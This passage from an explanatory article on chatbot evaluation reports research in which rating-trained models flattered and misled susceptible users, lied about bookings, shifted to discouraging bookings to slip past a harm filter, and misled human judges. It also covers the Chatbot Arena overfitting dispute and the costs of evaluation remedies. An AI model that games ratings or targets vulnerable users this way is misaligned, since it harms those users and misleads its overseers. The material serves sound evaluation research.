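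They then ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and models trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference from it. The test messages did not resemble the conversations in which the models had learned to misbehave.

A random sample of real conversations would not help much either. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations concern personal troubles, and 2% of those come from users whom the model treats badly. That is 0.04% of all conversations. A reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one of these. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, there would be 480,000 of them, and average ratings would still be higher than ever.

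A better check would send the model pairs of messages that differ only in what they reveal about the user. Williams and colleagues did this to illustrate the effect, and the same trained model gave the two users very different advice. But they already knew which trait to vary, which a team investigating its own chatbot would have to guess.

Two safeguards worked only partly. When the researchers mixed in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, the model scored better on the standard tests but remained harmful in the personal conversations. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm and stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the filter was less likely to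 catch this.

The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted harm that checks of average behaviour miss. It cannot show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated susceptible users gave approval. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, became more harmful too, but those tests also used simulated users. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human judgements led models to mislead their judges on factual and coding questions.

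Later evidence comes from products. Meta trained its assistant to earn hearts, and OpenAI added a reward for thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's training. In both cases, the change in tone was visible in ordinary replies. Flattery of only a few susceptible users would have been much harder to notice.

A machine grader can cause the same trouble as a user. Anthropic took this risk when it had Claude models grade both the training against sycophancy and the final test. Informal judgement can also be misled. Thane Ruthenis, quoted in Willison (2025), guesses that one version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 was popular mostly because of its more appealing personality, and that vibe checks of intelligence are easy to game in this way.

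### Chatbot Arena

The best-known public dispute about overfitting in chat models concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023. A visitor types a message, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a strength π (pi) and assumes that

chance that model *i* beats model *j* = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

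In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million votes and argued that companies had overfit to the site, even though its visitors keep asking new questions, which should make overfitting hard. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March. When a company publishes only the best of 27 scores, that score can be high partly by luck.

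To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is about 1.1 standard errors, which is consistent with chance, but a company that published the higher score would still benefit. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors that probably reflects some real difference.

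How much a company could gain this way is less clear. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures from simulations: about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, disputes a claim of more than 100 points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. A rough calculation suggests a smaller effect from luck alone. The two identical models had standard errors of about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal versions would exceed its true score by two standard errors, or a little over 20 points. The excess would be smaller with more votes per version.

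A leaderboard may also score a different version of a model from the one users get, as seems to have happened with Llama 4. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Maverick model reached second place in early April, which puzzled people who had tried it and found it worse than models ranked below it. The leaderboard version was apparently slightly different from the one available to users, since Meta had "optimized" it "for conversationality". If so, even a perfectly accurate score would not have measured the model people were using.

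Companies can also train on what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with different amounts of Arena data, then had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult Arena questions. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
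| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers read this as a sign of overfitting. But the Arena data may have made the model better at answering open questions in general, which a multiple-choice test would hardly detect. A fairer test would use messages from a different group of chatbot users. Repeated messages probably contributed too, since 7.3% of the messages from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

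LMArena rejected the study's conclusions. It said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, and according to The Decoder, it considers testing beforehand a legitimate way to find out which version people prefer. That is fair when the versions really differ. Willison replied that this avoids the main point, which is that a company can still choose its best scorer and hide the rest. Whether that choice inflates the published score depends partly on which votes count. If the score used only votes cast after the choice, it would not include the luck that helped that version get chosen.

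Part of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena put open models at 40.9% in its statistics and accused the study of counting only 8.8%. Singh and colleagues estimated the share of the data at 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with published weights but other restrictions. Together these come to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena said it was working with them to amend the disputed claims. The abstract for the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still mentions the 27 private versions but attributes them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

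### When heavy reuse did little harm

Some test sets remain useful for comparing programs even after years of reuse. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image-recognition programs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new photographs and tested existing programs on them. On one of their new sets, the top 12 programs each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points of accuracy when allowed five guesses per photograph. None moved more than one place in the ranking, so someone choosing a program by its old rank would have chosen almost as well as someone using the new one.

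Kaggle's competitions offer another way to check for overfitting. Competitors see their scores on one part of the hidden data on a public leaderboard, while a private part decides the final result. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a contest on judging photographs and found little overfitting. If anything, the leading entries did slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, by an amount that chance could explain. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of competitions, finds that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

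One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who use a test set only to check whether the latest version is clearly better than the last one are in effect using the Ladder. People who chase small gains do worse. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest in which the team leading the public board had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and finished eighth.

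However, a fall in rank does not always mean overfitting. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports on a search-engine contest in which the top entry on public queries ranked third or fourth on average on private ones. There were 5,793 public queries and only 45 private ones, so chance alone would have changed the ranking.

The ImageNet and Kaggle results are reassuring about repeated testing, but a chatbot team usually works under less favourable conditions:

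- A photograph's label stays the same whatever program looks at it. A user or grader can be charmed by a reply, so training can raise the score without improving the answer.
- Kaggle's competitors cannot see the hidden answers. A chatbot team often reads the failures in its test set and repairs them one by one.
- The photograph contest used 3,600 public cases. A set of 200 conversations contains much more chance variation to overfit to.
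- What people ask changes. On Chatbot Arena, messages in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so an old test set can become unrepresentative even if nobody overfits to it.

A stable ranking may also not be enough for a team that needs to know the actual failure rate. If every version's true failure rate is 5% higher than its rate on the test, the team will choose the right version but think it is safer than it is.

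### What the remedies cost

Drawing a fresh random sample for each release is the most dependable remedy for examples the team has already fixed, versions that won by luck and test sets that have been used too often. But reading 1,000 conversations takes one person two weeks, and using different samples makes releases harder to compare. If the old version failed in 2.0% of last quarter's sample and the new one fails in 2.6% of this quarter's, the difference has a standard error of almost 0.7 points and could easily be chance. Running both versions on the new messages gives a more precise comparison, but the team then has to keep the old version available and grade it again.

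A sealed set, which the developers may test on but never read, allows comparisons over several years. Someone outside the team has to guard it, run the tests and report the results. The developers cannot use it to find out why a version failed, and it slowly goes out of date. If an outside organisation holds the set, nobody else can easily check whether the questions are good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluation by organisations that hide some or all of their methods.

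Even a sealed set wears out if developers see its scores often enough, so the team should limit what each test reveals. Suppose a team will test ten successive versions and wants every score to be within 3 points of the truth with 95% confidence. If it learns only whether each version passed, its first version can lead to two possible second versions, four possible third ones and so on, or 1,023 in all. Putting *k* = 1,023 into the earlier formula gives the number of conversations it needs. The same reasoning covers more detailed reports:

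| Arrangement | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| One test of one version | 2,050 |
| Ten tests on one set, reporting only pass or fail | 5,900 |
| Ten tests on one set, reporting scores to a tenth of a point | 36,600 |
| Ten tests, each on a fresh set | 33,300 in total |

These figures allow for the worst case, and most teams could manage with fewer conversations. If the team sees only whether each version passed or failed, one sealed set needs far fewer conversations than ten fresh sets combined, but reporting detailed scores removes that advantage. The drawback of pass-or-fail reports is that engineers will not know whether a version that failed came close.

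Rotating the readers keeps one person's taste from defining "better" for years. New readers need training, and they may apply the criteria differently, so a change of staff can look like a change in the chatbot. Having old and new readers grade some of the same conversations will reveal this, though those conversations must be read twice. Experience can also improve a reader's judgment. Ruthenis at first admired the reports of an AI tool called Deep Research, and only later came to think that most of them were "AI slop underneath". A team that replaced its readers every month might keep losing the people who had learned to notice poor content beneath a polished style.

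Keeping separate data for repair and judgement lets engineers read failures as closely as they like. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a similar division for scientists, who would form hypotheses on one set of data and confirm them on another before publishing. Dividing the data makes each part smaller, which is most a problem for rare faults. A team that has found only six examples of a dangerous reply may not want to hide three of them from the people trying to fix the fault. The team also has to keep each user's conversations together in one part, and do the same with near-copies of a message. Otherwise it will test its repairs on examples very similar to ones it has already seen.

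None of this protects against a model that has learned to get high ratings from its judge without giving better answers. To guard against that, the team needs a separate measure as well as separate data. If it trains on thumbs ratings, for example, it could have doctors check a sample of medical answers and never use their verdicts as a reward. Expert time is expensive, and the arrangement is hard to keep up because, once the doctors find a serious fault, their verdicts are the best available material for training it away. A team that uses them will need another independent check.
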